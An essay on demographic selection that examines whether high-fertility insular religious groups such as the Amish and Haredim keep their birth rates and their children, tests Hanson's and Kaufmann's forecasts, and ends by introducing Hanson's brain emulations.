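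The share of its children that a group must keep to avoid shrinking depends heavily on family size. Where replacement is 2.1 children per woman, a group that recruits nobody must keep at least 2.1 divided by its own fertility rate. That is 84 per cent at 2.5 children per woman, 70 per cent at three and 35 per cent at six, so a group averaging six could lose almost two-thirds of its daughters in every generation without shrinking. Couples who simply like having three children have little influence over whether seven in ten of their daughters will do the same. If selection is to reverse the decline in fertility through upbringing, it will probably have to work through communities that have much larger families or much stronger ways of keeping their young people.

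## Do high-fertility religious groups keep their birth rates and their children?

A few communities with very large families have grown for generations inside rich, low-fertility countries. Most limit their members' contact with the surrounding culture. To keep growing without recruits, such a group needs each woman to have, on average, more than one daughter who stays. The calculations below divide a group's fertility rate by 2.1 to get the number of daughters per woman.

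### The Amish

The Amish are Anabaptist Christians whose ancestors moved from Europe to North America in the 1700s and early 1800s. They travel by horse and buggy, mostly speak a German dialect called Pennsylvania Dutch, and restrict telephones and the internet. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but growth since 2017 implies 22 years, and growth in the latest year alone implies 28. The single-year figure may be well off, because the college assembles its estimates from almanacs, newspapers and local informants, but the Amish are probably growing a little more slowly than the 20-year figure implies.

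Amish fertility has long been hard to measure nationally because most American surveys cannot identify Amish households. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, used two methods to estimate it. They searched the American Community Survey, which questions about three million people a year, for Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, and then for narrower groups of them, such as those living on farms without a phone. They also compiled 71 directories that the Amish print for their own use, covering 54,731 households. Both methods gave a total fertility rate of just over six children per woman, about the same as an earlier study found for Amish women born in the 1950s.

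The fertility trend since 2000 depends on which households the researchers count. Among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, fertility rose in the first decade and then fell until 2020–21. Among speakers of Germanic languages in homes without phones, it rose over the whole period. This may not be a real increase, because if less strict families have been getting phones, the households still without them are increasingly strict. Stone and colleagues conclude that any decline is very modest.

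They also looked for signs of birth control. Where couples don't limit births, married women's fertility falls with age in a well-known pattern, and a steeper fall suggests that some couples choose to stop having children. The strictest Amish households, those on farms without phones, showed no sign of this, while the wider Amish population showed a little.

Elizabethtown College estimates that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults. *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) gives a range from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the branch. Converts add almost nothing to the Amish population. No more than 200 outsiders have joined since about 1930, and many later left.

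At six children per woman, the average Amish woman has 2.86 daughters. If 85 per cent of them stay, each generation is 2.4 times as large as the one before. If mothers are 28 on average when they give birth, the population would double every 22 years, which matches its growth since 2017. With five children per woman and 80 per cent retention, each generation would still be 1.9 times as large as the last. At 85 per cent retention, growth would stop only if fertility fell to about 2.5 children per woman.

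### Haredi Jews in Israel

Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews follow rabbinic authority closely and live largely apart from other Israelis. Many of the men study religious texts full time instead of taking a job. In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) estimate that Israel has 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9 per cent of its population. They identify Haredim in government records, mainly by where people live and which schools they attended. The Jerusalem Post reports a higher estimate from the Israel Democracy Institute of 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent.

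Haredi fertility in Israel rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to a peak of 7.3 in 2003, while the country was becoming rich. Regev and Miletzky attribute the rise to the spread of full-time religious study and the growing religious value of a large family. Fertility then fell to 6.2 in 2020 and was the same in 2023. Ynetnews' *Israel's high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* cites a slightly higher figure of 6.5 for 2022 from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics.

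Haredi fertility has varied more than the averages show. In 2023, the rates in the three main streams were 7.0 among the Hasidim, whose communities are each led by a rebbe; 6.6 among the Litvaks, who put most weight on study; and 5.3 among the Sephardim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. The Sephardi rate was about 7 in the 1950s and early 1960s, fell to 4.9 in the 1970s, rose to 6.9 by 2003 and then fell again. In the Haredi town of Elad, fertility fell from 8.5 to 5.2 in just over twenty years. These changes were too fast to be genetic, and norms can evidently shift this quickly in either direction, even in a group committed to large families.

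Haredi fertility may fall further. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) forecasts that by the end of the 2030s completed fertility will be 4.3 children for Haredi women, 2.3 for other religious Jewish women and about 1.7 for secular and less observant ones, based on births to women now in their twenties. But Haredim are marrying later, with about 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 married in 2024, compared with 46 per cent in 2014. If women who marry later make up for the delay by having more children in their thirties, the forecast of 4.3 is too low.

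Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* gives 13.3 per cent for people aged 20 to 64. About 1.5 per cent of other young Jews become Haredi, which offsets part of the loss. Together, these flows lower the group's growth from 3.85 to 3.45 per cent a year. Children leave too, probably with their parents. Between 2013 and 2015, Haredi schools had about 7.5 per cent fewer pupils than past births implied, according to the Taub Center.

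| Group | Children per woman | Daughters per woman | Share who stay | Daughters who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 6.0 | 2.86 | 85% | 2.4 |
| Amish, cautious figures | 5.0 | 2.38 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Haredim | 6.2 | 2.95 | 86.5% | 2.6 |
| Sephardi Haredim | 5.3 | 2.52 | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Haredim at the fertility forecast for the 2030s | 4.3 | 2.05 | 86.5% | 1.8 |

The table applies the overall Haredi retention rate to the Sephardim, whose own rate may be higher or lower. Even so, every product of fertility and retention is well above one, and at today's retention Haredi fertility would have to fall to about 2.4 before the group stopped growing. The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes fertility and retention move independently. Among the Amish, the branches that farm least have both the smallest families and the lowest retention. If looser community life lowers both, their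 product can fall much faster than either one.

Leaving also affects the group's long-run size. A Taub Center study found that accounting for movement between religious streams lowered the projected Haredi share of Israeli Jews in 2059 from about 50 per cent to about 35 per cent.

### Hanson's three examples

Hanson's 2009 essay also relied on the Hutterites, the Mormons and the Hmong. Fifteen years later, it is possible to check whether these groups have kept their birth rates, though that is too little time to refute a forecast about the distant future.

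The Hutterites are Anabaptists like the Amish, but they live in self-sufficient colonies, mostly in Canada. Demographers have used them as a benchmark for fertility when couples don't limit births. Married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had around ten children each, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, and colony preachers checked the family records. Fertility fell in the second half of the twentieth century, and more recent estimates for the Hutterites and similar groups are around five children per woman. That would still produce growth if only 42 per cent of the children stayed. The Hutterites are therefore probably still growing, but they are also the clearest case of a strict, isolated community whose families shrank by half.

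Mormons, members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, have done much worse by Hanson's standard. The church grew from 14.1 million members in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, an 18 per cent rise that includes converts. It added 121,000 children to its rolls in 2010, 94,000 in 2019 and 65,000 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. By then, fertility in Utah, where about two-thirds of people are Mormon, had fallen below replacement for the first time. Utah County, which is almost 90 per cent Mormon, had lower fertility in 2020 than Salt Lake County, where Mormons are a smaller share, had in 2010. Mormons may still have more children than their neighbours, but the gap is closing.

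The Hmong are harder to assess because they are an ethnic group, with no church membership to keep or lose, and because many of those in the United States arrived as refugees. Fertility rates for new immigrants are often misleadingly high, since couples have children soon after they arrive. Among Hispanic women in the United States, for example, the total fertility rate in the 1990s and 2000s was between 2.6 and 3, but they ended up with only 2.2 to 2.6 children each. Neither Shetler and Anderson nor Stone and colleagues include the Hmong in their lists of groups with persistently high fertility, which is weak evidence against Hanson's choice of them.

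So one of Hanson's examples has largely converged with the surrounding population, families in another are half their former size, and the third is unclear. The two strongest cases, the Amish and the Haredim, were not on his list, though he has since written about "Amish-like insular fertile subcultures".

The American blogger Kevin Drum argues in *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, on Jabberwocking, that insular groups stay small and that groups which open up lose their high fertility: "Big and insular just isn't a stable combination." The Haredim are a partial counterexample, since they make up an eighth of Israel's population and still have more than six children per woman. But their fertility is lowest where they live among other Israelis, at 3.4 in Tel Aviv and 4.4 in Petah Tikva, compared with 7.1 in the all-Haredi town of Modi'in Illit. Living in a mixed city may not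 be what makes their families smaller, since families who already want a less strict life may choose to live there.

### How strict groups keep large families and keep their children

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be Amish or Haredi, and these groups differ from their neighbours in dozens of ways. So although most of the explanations below are well documented as descriptions, the evidence that they identify causes is much weaker.

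High-fertility religious groups such as the Haredim and the Amish marry early, and nearly all their members marry. Among Israelis aged 25 to 29, 9 per cent of Haredim are single, compared with 64 per cent of other Jews. Only about 2 per cent of births to Pennsylvania Dutch speakers are outside marriage, compared with 35 per cent of all American births. Stone and colleagues calculated that American women would have 4.1 children on average if they were married throughout their childbearing years, and Amish women between 7.1 and 11.2, depending on the sample. Amish women therefore have more children partly because they spend more of those years married, and partly because married couples keep having children for longer. More years of marriage clearly lead to more births, but this doesn't explain why these groups marry young.

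**Women's roles.** Drum says such groups succeed because they keep women at home and poorly educated. The Amish fit this description fairly well, but the Haredim don't. Employment among Haredi women rose from 47 to 81 per cent, according to Ynetnews, while fertility fell only from 7.2 to 6.5 between 2000 and 2022. The share of Haredi women with a degree has also risen, to 16 per cent overall and nearly 19 per cent among those in their early thirties. Many Haredi women support their families while their husbands study. About 40 per cent of employed Haredi women work in education, compared with 16 per cent of other Jewish women, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Jobs in community schools may be easier to combine with a large family than most others. Regev and Miletzky suggest that the move into more demanding professions may now be helping to lower Haredi fertility. Restrictions on women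 don't guarantee large families. Until recently, Saudi Arabia required women to get a male guardian's permission to work or travel, yet its fertility has fallen close to replacement.

**Schooling and separation.** American law lets Amish children leave school earlier than others, and few go on to college. Haredi children attend their own schools, where boys concentrate on religious study. This keeps young people within their communities and leaves them with few qualifications that outside employers recognise. Some Haredi parents are now choosing a state-supervised Haredi track, which grew from 1,322 primary pupils in 2014 to 23,918 in 2026, still less than 8 per cent of Haredi primary pupils. Regev and Miletzky attribute this growth more to economic pressure than to changes in belief. It is unknown whether limited schooling itself leads to large families, but the studies of compulsory schooling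 laws give little reason to think so.

**Whom people admire.** Small families can spread when successful people have few children and others copy them. Among the Amish, by contrast, the people others look up to tend to have large families. Preachers urge young adults to marry and have many children, and marriage and a first child bring a standing in the community that single and childless people can't easily gain. Church leaders must be men whose families are in good order, which in practice means having several children.

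Shetler and Anderson tested whether this influence spreads between neighbours. They studied 5,706 Amish households in Holmes County, Ohio, one of the two largest settlements, and measured how close each lived to ordained church leaders and to strict and lenient families. Living near a leader was associated with more births in strict households that had finished having children and in lenient households that were still having them. They found no such link for strict households still having children or for lenient ones that had finished. This pattern is hard to explain if leaders influence all their neighbours alike. Families also choose where to live, and Shetler and Anderson point out that their data, collected at a single point in time, can't show cause and effect.

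**Farming.** In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the share of Amish men who farm has declined steadily without a matching fall in family size, according to a researcher's account in Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish*. Some observers expect Amish fertility to fall as farmland becomes harder to afford and more Amish take up other work, because farmers have larger families than other Amish. But farmers may have larger families because farming attracts those most committed to Amish life.

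Many of these groups make leaving hard by shunning former members or keeping them at a distance. The Amish are known for this, though Stone and colleagues note that practice varies widely between branches. People who leave may lose their family, friends and customers at once, and must start again with little schooling, perhaps working in a second language. Haredi men have faced another obstacle, because Israeli law has exempted them from conscription only while they study full time and hold no job.

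These difficulties probably deter some people from leaving, but they are easy to exaggerate. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* describes a survey by Out for Change, an Israeli organisation that helps people who leave Haredi society. Two-thirds of leavers in the survey still called themselves observant or traditional, and many reported good relations with their families. Army service does not seem to be what draws men out either. According to The Jerusalem Post, most of the 663 former soldiers from Haredi homes whom the organisation surveyed had left the community before they enlisted.

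Departures may also change the makeup of the group that remains. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran have argued that the Amish undergo selection for "Amishness", because in every generation the young people least suited to the life leave and have their children elsewhere. They report that 18 to 24 per cent of young Amish once left, compared with 10 to 15 per cent more recently. This fall would fit their idea, but it could also have happened because modern life has grown more different from Amish life and less attractive to young Amish. Any such selection may favour hard work, conformity or respect for authority more than a wish for children. In that case, large families would last only while the community expected them.

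**Money.** Haredi parents and interest-free loan funds help young couples buy a home, usually around the time they marry. The state has also helped through allowances for each child. It cut these sharply in the early 2000s, and Haredi fertility, which had been rising for decades, began to fall in 2003 or 2004. This is the best evidence that any single item on the list affects births, because the change came from outside the community. But rising employment among women, and later rising housing costs, may also have contributed to the fall. The fall was smaller than expected, so the allowances can explain only a small part of why Haredi families are three times as large as those in most rich countries.

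### Religious and secular families

Eric Kaufmann applied the same reasoning to religion in general in his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* Religious people have more children than secular people, and strict believers have more than moderate ones. Most children raised in strict groups also stay in them. Kaufmann concluded that societies would in time become more religious, and that strict believers would make up a larger part of them. The writer Phillip Longman had already predicted a return to patriarchal, religious families. Econlib (2006) quotes his prediction, along with the economist Arnold Kling's reply that technology now changes faster than populations do.

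Kaufmann's premise about births has held up well, but his premise about keeping children has held up well only in the strictest groups. The sociologists Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer found in 2019 that fertility among religious people in the United States had fallen roughly in step with everyone else's. According to Arenberg and colleagues, the share of Americans who reported being religious in a national survey fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

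Suppose, purely for illustration, that religious women have 2.3 children on average and other women 1.8. If 57 per cent of women are religious, their children make up 63 per cent of the next generation. If a net 9 per cent or so of those children left religion, the religious share would stay at 57 per cent. If nearly a third left, it would fall to 43 per cent, despite the gap of half a child per woman.

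Other evidence suggests losses of this size are plausible. Ynetnews' *Switching sides* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which about 28 per cent of American adults no longer identified with their childhood religion. Some moved to another faith, but Christianity has lost more people than it has gained in many of the countries surveyed. Pew had earlier projected that the share of Americans without a religion would rise from 16 to 25 per cent by 2050, but it reached 25 per cent around 2020.

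Several groups that Kaufmann expected to drive growth have also fallen short of his expectations. He cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30 per cent a decade, but the church grew by 18 per cent in the 2010s. Evangelical Protestants make up a smaller share of each younger generation in the United States. Hispanic Americans, whose large Catholic families were expected to raise the religious share of the population, now have fertility below replacement, and fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers call themselves Catholic.

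The Quiverfull movement, which rejects birth control on religious grounds, had only tens of thousands of members, and one of its leading organisations closed after its head resigned in 2013. Even if the movement had doubled every 18 years, its membership in 2100 would have equalled less than 1 per cent of today's American population.

Small European sects show a similar pattern. In the 1980s, Laestadian Lutherans, a revivalist group in Finland, had about 5.5 children per woman. In Larsmö, a small town where many of them live, births in 2019 and 2020 implied a rate between 3 and 3.5. Many of the town's young people leave when they reach adulthood, though some may keep their faith. In Urk and Staphorst, strongholds of strict Calvinism in the Netherlands, the number of births has been flat for about thirty years, while births in the country as a whole fell by some 15 per cent.

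Mainstream churches have lost much of their advantage in births. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* reports that practising Catholic women in Britain born in the 1930s had 3.5 children on average, while those born in the 1950s had about two. The average recovered to 2.5 in the youngest cohort, so Catholic women still have more children than others. Overall, though, differences between religious groups have narrowed. Practising Protestants stayed around replacement level throughout. A religious community at replacement level can become a larger part of a shrinking population, but only if very few of its children leave the religion.

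Such forecasts have caused most alarm about Muslims in Europe. Between 2005 and 2010 their fertility rate was about 2.2, compared with 1.5 for other Europeans, and it was below replacement in Germany, Italy and Spain. Pew later put it at 2.6, after a period of heavy migration. Part of that rise may be the temporary effect of arrival described above, which researchers have also found among Turkish women in Germany. Migration accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in Europe's Muslim population between 2010 and 2016. The Muslim share will probably keep growing, because Muslims are younger than other Europeans and have somewhat larger families. But this growth comes mostly from migration, age and other Europeans' very small families, and there is little sign of a large group that resists the decline in fertility.

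Muslim countries have followed the same path, and Turkey and Iran now have lower fertility than France. In Israel, Arab women, most of whom are Muslim, had 6.2 children each in 1973, and they had more than Haredi women for most of the 1970s, according to Regev and Miletzky. Some Israelis forecast at the time that Jews would become a minority. Arab fertility has since fallen to 2.6, as women gained schooling and paid work. In 1975 there was good reason to expect that the Arabs, not the Haredim, would still have large families fifty years later.

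Kaufmann's broader claim could still come true for the world as a whole, because the world's population could become more religious even if every country became more secular. People without a religion are concentrated in countries with very low fertility, above all in East Asia, while Christianity and Islam are growing in sub-Saharan Africa, where families are largest. The outcome depends on how long fertility stays high in sub-Saharan Africa, where the average had already fallen from 6.8 children per woman in 1980 to 4.6 by around 2020.

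## Which values would selection bring back, and how soon?

A group that recruits almost nobody grows only if its women have enough daughters who stay. Selection therefore favours anything that raises births or keeps children in the group, and a love of children is only one example. A couple who wanted two children but have six because their church forbids contraception leave as many descendants as a couple who wanted six, and may leave more if the same obedience keeps their children in the church.

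Selection could also act on inherited temperament. Before reliable contraception, people with strong sexual desire tended to have more children whether or not they wanted them. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that this has ended and that selection can now act instead on the wish for children and on a readiness to accept teachings that encourage large families. These traits would lead to different societies, since people who want more children could otherwise live much as secular people do now, while people who accept such teachings would probably be devout. The evidence from Danish twins and from the Amish gives little reason to assume that parents mainly pass on a wish for children.

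### Hanson's insular future

Hanson's essay *The Insular Fertile Future*, on Overcoming Bias, starts from the view that the world's elites admire professional success more than parenthood, and that mass media spread this attitude everywhere, so a group that wants to keep having large families must shield its young people from it. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman, an open community that has six and keeps 30 per cent of them shrinks by 14 per cent each generation, while an insular one that has three and keeps 85 per cent grows by 21 per cent. Hanson therefore expects selection to favour insularity and fertility together.

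Hanson thinks the winners will probably descend from traditional religious communities, because nearly all insular, fertile groups today are of that kind. He prefers this outcome to extinction but fears what could be lost, including democracy, pacifism, gender equality, sexual freedom, due process, open inquiry and modern art forms. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares the future heirs of modern civilisation to medieval monks, who decided which Roman manuscripts to copy and which to throw away. He advises people to work out which parts of modern knowledge such heirs would value on their own terms, and to put those parts into simple, small-scale forms. Economists, for example, could separate what they know about reaching any social goal from advice that assumes the goals of recent societies.

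Which values would be lost depends on which group comes to dominate the population. The Amish, for example, are pacifists, and four in five Haredi women have jobs. Hanson's reasoning implies that the dominant group will keep its distance from outsiders, but not which doctrines it will hold.

As a remedy, Hanson proposes that the dominant culture encourage new subcultures that keep most of its values and experiment only with marriage, gender roles and parenting. He mentions home schooling, polyamory and swinging as signs that such variety is possible. One reader replied that he had offered no evidence that polyamory or swinging is associated with having more children. Hanson doubts that the dominant culture will become tolerant enough, and says he sees no good solution yet.

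### American opinion on the family

Researchers can already measure selection on some values. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, analysed the answers that 12,017 American adults gave to a long-running national survey between 2004 and 2018. For each additional sibling a respondent had, opposition to abortion on request was 2.6 percentage points higher and opposition to same-sex marriage was 2.3 points higher.

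To estimate the effect on overall opinion, they weighted each person by one divided by the number of children in the family he or she grew up in. Someone from a family with four children counted a quarter as much as an only child, which removes the numerical advantage of large families. Reweighting lowered opposition to abortion from 57 to 53 per cent and opposition to same-sex marriage from 41 to 38 per cent.

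Over the same fourteen years, about half a generation, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58 to 25 per cent. Differences in family size raised opposition by about three points over a full generation, so other influences moved opinion in the liberal direction roughly twenty times as fast per year. Even so, there were 54.8 million opponents in 2018, about 7.9 million more than if opinion had been unrelated to family size.

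Opinion on abortion changed much less, so a rise in opposition caused by selection would have been easier to detect. But opposition did not rise. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds little difference between generations and a liberal drift since the early 2000s. Support for legal abortion was higher in 2022 than in any other year in the series.

Religion and schooling account for most of the link between family size and views on abortion and same-sex marriage. When Vogl and Freese adjusted for both, the association shrank by more than 80 per cent for abortion and by at least 70 per cent for same-sex marriage. Views on public spending, immigration and guns had weaker links with family size, some of them in the opposite direction, and Republicans did not have more children than other people. *Political Attitude and Fertility* finds, in the same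 survey, that people who call themselves more conservative have more children. But higher fertility seems to be linked mainly to traditional views about sex and the family, which go with religious practice.

The reweighting may not show what would have happened if all the parents had really had the same number of children, because they might also have brought them up differently. Vogl and Freese do not claim that having siblings makes anyone conservative.

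In *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, Fieder and Huber find a pattern similar to the American one in two large European surveys. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* adds that the timing of births matters as well as their number, because the children of younger mothers become adults sooner. If people with traditional views about gender start families earlier, their views become more common even when they have no more children than others.

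### Genes linked to schooling

Selection also acts on genes, and geneticists have studied those linked to schooling most closely. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants, for more than 100,000 Icelanders. The score explained only 3.7 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed in education. Among people born between 1910 and 1975, each one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

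A parent passes on half of his or her genes, so the change in the average score that mothers cause in one generation is

(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 = −0.015 standard deviations

where 2.84 is the average number of children these women had. Fathers add −0.010. People with high scores also have their children later, which slows their contribution to later generations a little more. Altogether, Kong and colleagues put the decline at about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation. At that rate the average would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation.

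The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. If the rest follows the same pattern, the decline is nearly three times as fast, and Kong and colleagues estimate that it would lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade over much of the twentieth century, probably because living conditions changed. As with same-sex marriage, selection produced a much smaller change than the one in the opposite direction.

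The women with high scores had fewer children before 30 and more afterwards. When Kong and colleagues left out births to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between score and family size disappeared. Most of the link remained when they compared women with equal schooling, so time spent in education was not the main reason for it. They suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. Selection in Iceland seems to have favoured having children very young, whatever the parents thought about education or large families.

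Later studies find effects that are also small, and not always in the same direction:

- *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* calculated scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people from the UK Biobank. Several shifted by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, although emigration or the choice of volunteers could have caused part of this.
- *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on schooling ran in opposite directions in men and women, as several Nordic studies had. In a study from Wisconsin, the genetic tendency towards schooling lowered the number of children only in men.
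- *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that variants now linked to schooling became more common there over the long run. Nobody went to school for most of that time, so selection must have favoured something else that the same variants affect.

So the direction of selection depends on how people live. Selection against these variants could weaken or reverse where the most educated women no longer have the fewest children.

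### How long it would take

Extinction through low fertility would be slow. Hanson calculates that seven billion people would take about 1,600 years to die out if their number halved every two generations, which means 33 halvings of 50 years each. A fertility rate of about 1.5, close to the current rate in the United States, Britain and France, would halve the population that quickly. At Taiwan's 2025 rate of 0.695, extinction would take a little over 500 years by the same calculation.

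Insular groups need less time to become a large part of humanity, if they keep growing at their current rate. The number of years a group needs to reach a tenth of humanity is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings required. The table holds world population constant at about 8.2 billion.

| Group | Size now | Doubling time | Years to reach 820 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, at the usual estimate | 421,200 | 20 years | 220 |
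| Amish, at their growth since 2017 | 421,200 | 22 years | 240 |
| Amish, at their growth in the latest year | 421,200 | 28 years | 305 |
| Haredim in Israel | 1.31 million | 20 years | 190 |

Such growth looks unimportant for a long time. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that fewer than three million Amish and Haredim would number about 100 million after a century of doubling every 20 years, a little over 1 per cent of humanity. But a group that kept doubling at that rate would grow from a tenth of humanity to half in less than 50 years. It would reach these shares sooner if the rest of the population were shrinking. If the rest of the world began halving every 50 years today, much faster than anyone projects, the Amish would make up a tenth of humanity in about 160 years.

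On the slower route, selection raises fertility gradually across the whole population. If fertility rose by 0.3 children per woman each generation, as Collins and Page assume, it would take two generations to go from 1.5 to 2.1. If it rose by 0.07 to 0.15, as the measured resemblance between parents and children implies, it would take four to nine generations, or 110 to 240 years. Both estimates assume that nothing else lowers fertility in the meantime.

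This route has had the longest time to work in France, where fertility began to fall in the late 1700s, before it fell in the rest of Europe. Some writers think the extra time for selection explains why the French have had more children than the Germans. But a commenter on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a review of Kaufmann's predictions, points out that French fertility is still below replacement after two centuries. The gap with Germany has also narrowed.

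### Could an insular group keep growing?

The Amish numbered about 5,000 in 1920. They have since doubled about six times, and would have to double about eleven more times to reach a tenth of humanity. Hanson accepts that this projection is naive. Replying to critics on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he does not think it is very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario.

Land is the obvious obstacle to Amish growth. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the United States could not hold 300 million Amish in small farming communities, and they would reach that number in about 190 years. They would have to farm less, as many already do, or move to cities, where they would meet the culture they are trying to avoid. Another reader answered that the danger is mixing with outsiders rather than living in cities, and that a larger Amish population could build its own towns.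 Haredi birth rates support this reply, since they are highest in towns where almost everyone is Haredi. A land shortage would therefore change how the Amish live and might lower their birth rate, but it need not stop their growth.

Dependence on the surrounding economy is a more serious problem. Critics say that the Amish and the Haredim flourish only because the modern societies around them supply what they do not produce. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replies that both groups existed long before their neighbours became technologically advanced, although they lived less well. But that does not show that they could grow as fast as they do today without modern neighbours. In the Roman Empire, only a third to a half of people survived to have children, so a woman needed four to six births to replace her generation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. If replacement took four births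 per woman, a group that averaged six children per woman and kept 85 per cent of them would double about every 80 years. If it took five, the group would hardly grow. An insular group that came to dominate the world would have to maintain vaccines, clean water and the industries behind them itself, because there would be fewer and fewer outsiders to do it.

Hanson expects the Amish dislike of technology to matter less once a shrinking world economy stops innovating. A reader of Overcoming Bias objects that industrial society can't stop innovating, because supply chains are always changing and someone has to redesign them. The same reader doubts that the Amish would still look down on innovation after centuries in which they had to fill every kind of job. If so, an Amish majority might keep much less of its ancestors' culture.

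Governments could also intervene. Hanson fears that a declining but powerful civilisation might force insular groups, while they are still small, to adopt its practices, which would lower their fertility and raise the risk of extinction. Milder measures might also have some effect. The Amish depend on an exemption that lets their children leave school early, and some people want to end that exemption. Haredi fertility began to fall at about the time Israel cut its child allowances. A group that made up a tenth of the voters could defend such arrangements more easily, but others would also find it harder to ignore.

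Some readers expect a lasting balance in which Amish families keep supplying children who switch to the low-fertility culture, as one suggested on Overcoming Bias. At six children per woman, about two-thirds of each generation would have to leave, far more than do now. Smaller changes in both births and departures, with births falling and departures rising, could produce the same balance.

Of these threats, a change in the groups' own habits has the most evidence. The Hutterites and the Haredim of Elad both came to have much smaller families within a few decades, so a forecast that assumes constant behaviour for two centuries could easily be wrong.

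### Did Christians outbreed the Romans?

Hanson's main historical precedent is the Roman Empire, where he says Christians outbred everyone else. The sociologist Rodney Stark made the best-known case for this in *The Rise of Christianity*. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, there were perhaps 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about six million by 300, a tenth of the empire, which requires growth of 40 per cent per decade. Stark argued that births accounted for part of this growth, because Christians condemned abortion, contraception and the killing of newborn babies, all of which were common among pagans.

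Births could not have supplied most of early Christianity's growth. Growth of 40 per cent per decade means nearly tripling in a 30-year generation. The empire's population was stable or growing slowly, so pagan women must have had about four to six children each. Unless far more of their children survived, Christian women would have needed between 11 and 16, which is more than the Hutterites had at their peak. The fourth century is even harder to explain by births. Christians went from about six million to forty million in a hundred years, and a reader of Overcoming Bias notes that pagan survival would have had to fall almost to zero for birth rates to produce that change. Emperors had by then begun to favour Christianity, and being Christian helped a career in government.

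A smaller version of Hanson's claim may be true. Roman cities lost people to disease and refilled from the countryside, so if urban Christians had more surviving children than their pagan neighbours, the cities could have become Christian partly through births. But Stark himself found that people join a new religion mostly through friends and relatives who already belong to it, so a group grows by conversion only if its members mix with outsiders. The Amish are insular and gain almost no converts.

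Other precedents are scarce. Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) described a race between a minority's births and the majority's power to assimilate the minority's children, and readers struggled to name a case where a minority had won through births alone. Populations have replaced one another, as the Anglo-Saxons did in much of Britain, but usually by military force. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, Hanson gives the example of France, which lost its dominant position in Europe partly because its birth rate fell first. That shows differences in fertility can shift the balance of power between countries. Within France, however, secular families had fewer children than religious ones for centuries, and the country still became secular.

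### Cheaper child-rearing

New technology could change the outcome before any of these groups becomes large. Readers of Overcoming Bias suggest artificial wombs, robot nannies and AI tutors as ways to reduce the burden of having children. In the model that Doepke and colleagues use, the parent who could earn 80,000 has two children when each takes up 10 per cent of working time. If machines cut that to 7.5 per cent, the same parent has three. Secular families would then have less reason to stay small, and insular groups that refuse phones might also refuse robot nannies.

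This would work only if people are held back by the money and time that children take. Payments to parents have had small effects so far, and if Kearney and Levine are right that priorities have shifted, many people would spend the time they saved on something else.

Even then, cheap child-rearing would speed up selection, because the few people who wanted very large families could have them. Suppose that one woman in a hundred has 20 children and the other 99 have an average of 1.5. Her children would make up 12 per cent of the next generation. If they inherited or learned her wish for a large family, the group would grow much faster than the Amish do, without needing farmland or a strict church. Selection would then act more directly on the desire for children than it does now. If governments raised children, as one reader proposes, parents' values would matter much less.

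Hanson calls robot parents a faint hope, and he expects innovation to slow as the population falls. But the changes he forecasts would take about two centuries, and world population has not begun to fall. His forecast of a shrinking economy also assumes that neither human-level artificial intelligence nor an end to ageing arrives first.

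## Does the argument hold when reproduction means copying?

Hanson has also worked out what might happen if human-level artificial intelligence, in the form of software copies of human brains, arrived before insular groups could grow large. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics to a world of such copies. Selection has the same role in the book as in his account of falling birth rates, but it takes months instead of centuries.

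### What an em is

An emulation, or em, starts with a scan of a particular person's brain, which records the features of its cells and how they connect. Engineers then build a computer model whose parts pass signals to each other in the same way. If the model is accurate enough, it has that person's memories, skills and temperament, responds to the world much as they would, and can do the same paid work. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early version of the argument, Hanson (1994) compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer without understanding how the program works. Engineers would need good models of small parts of the brain, but not a theory of intelligence.

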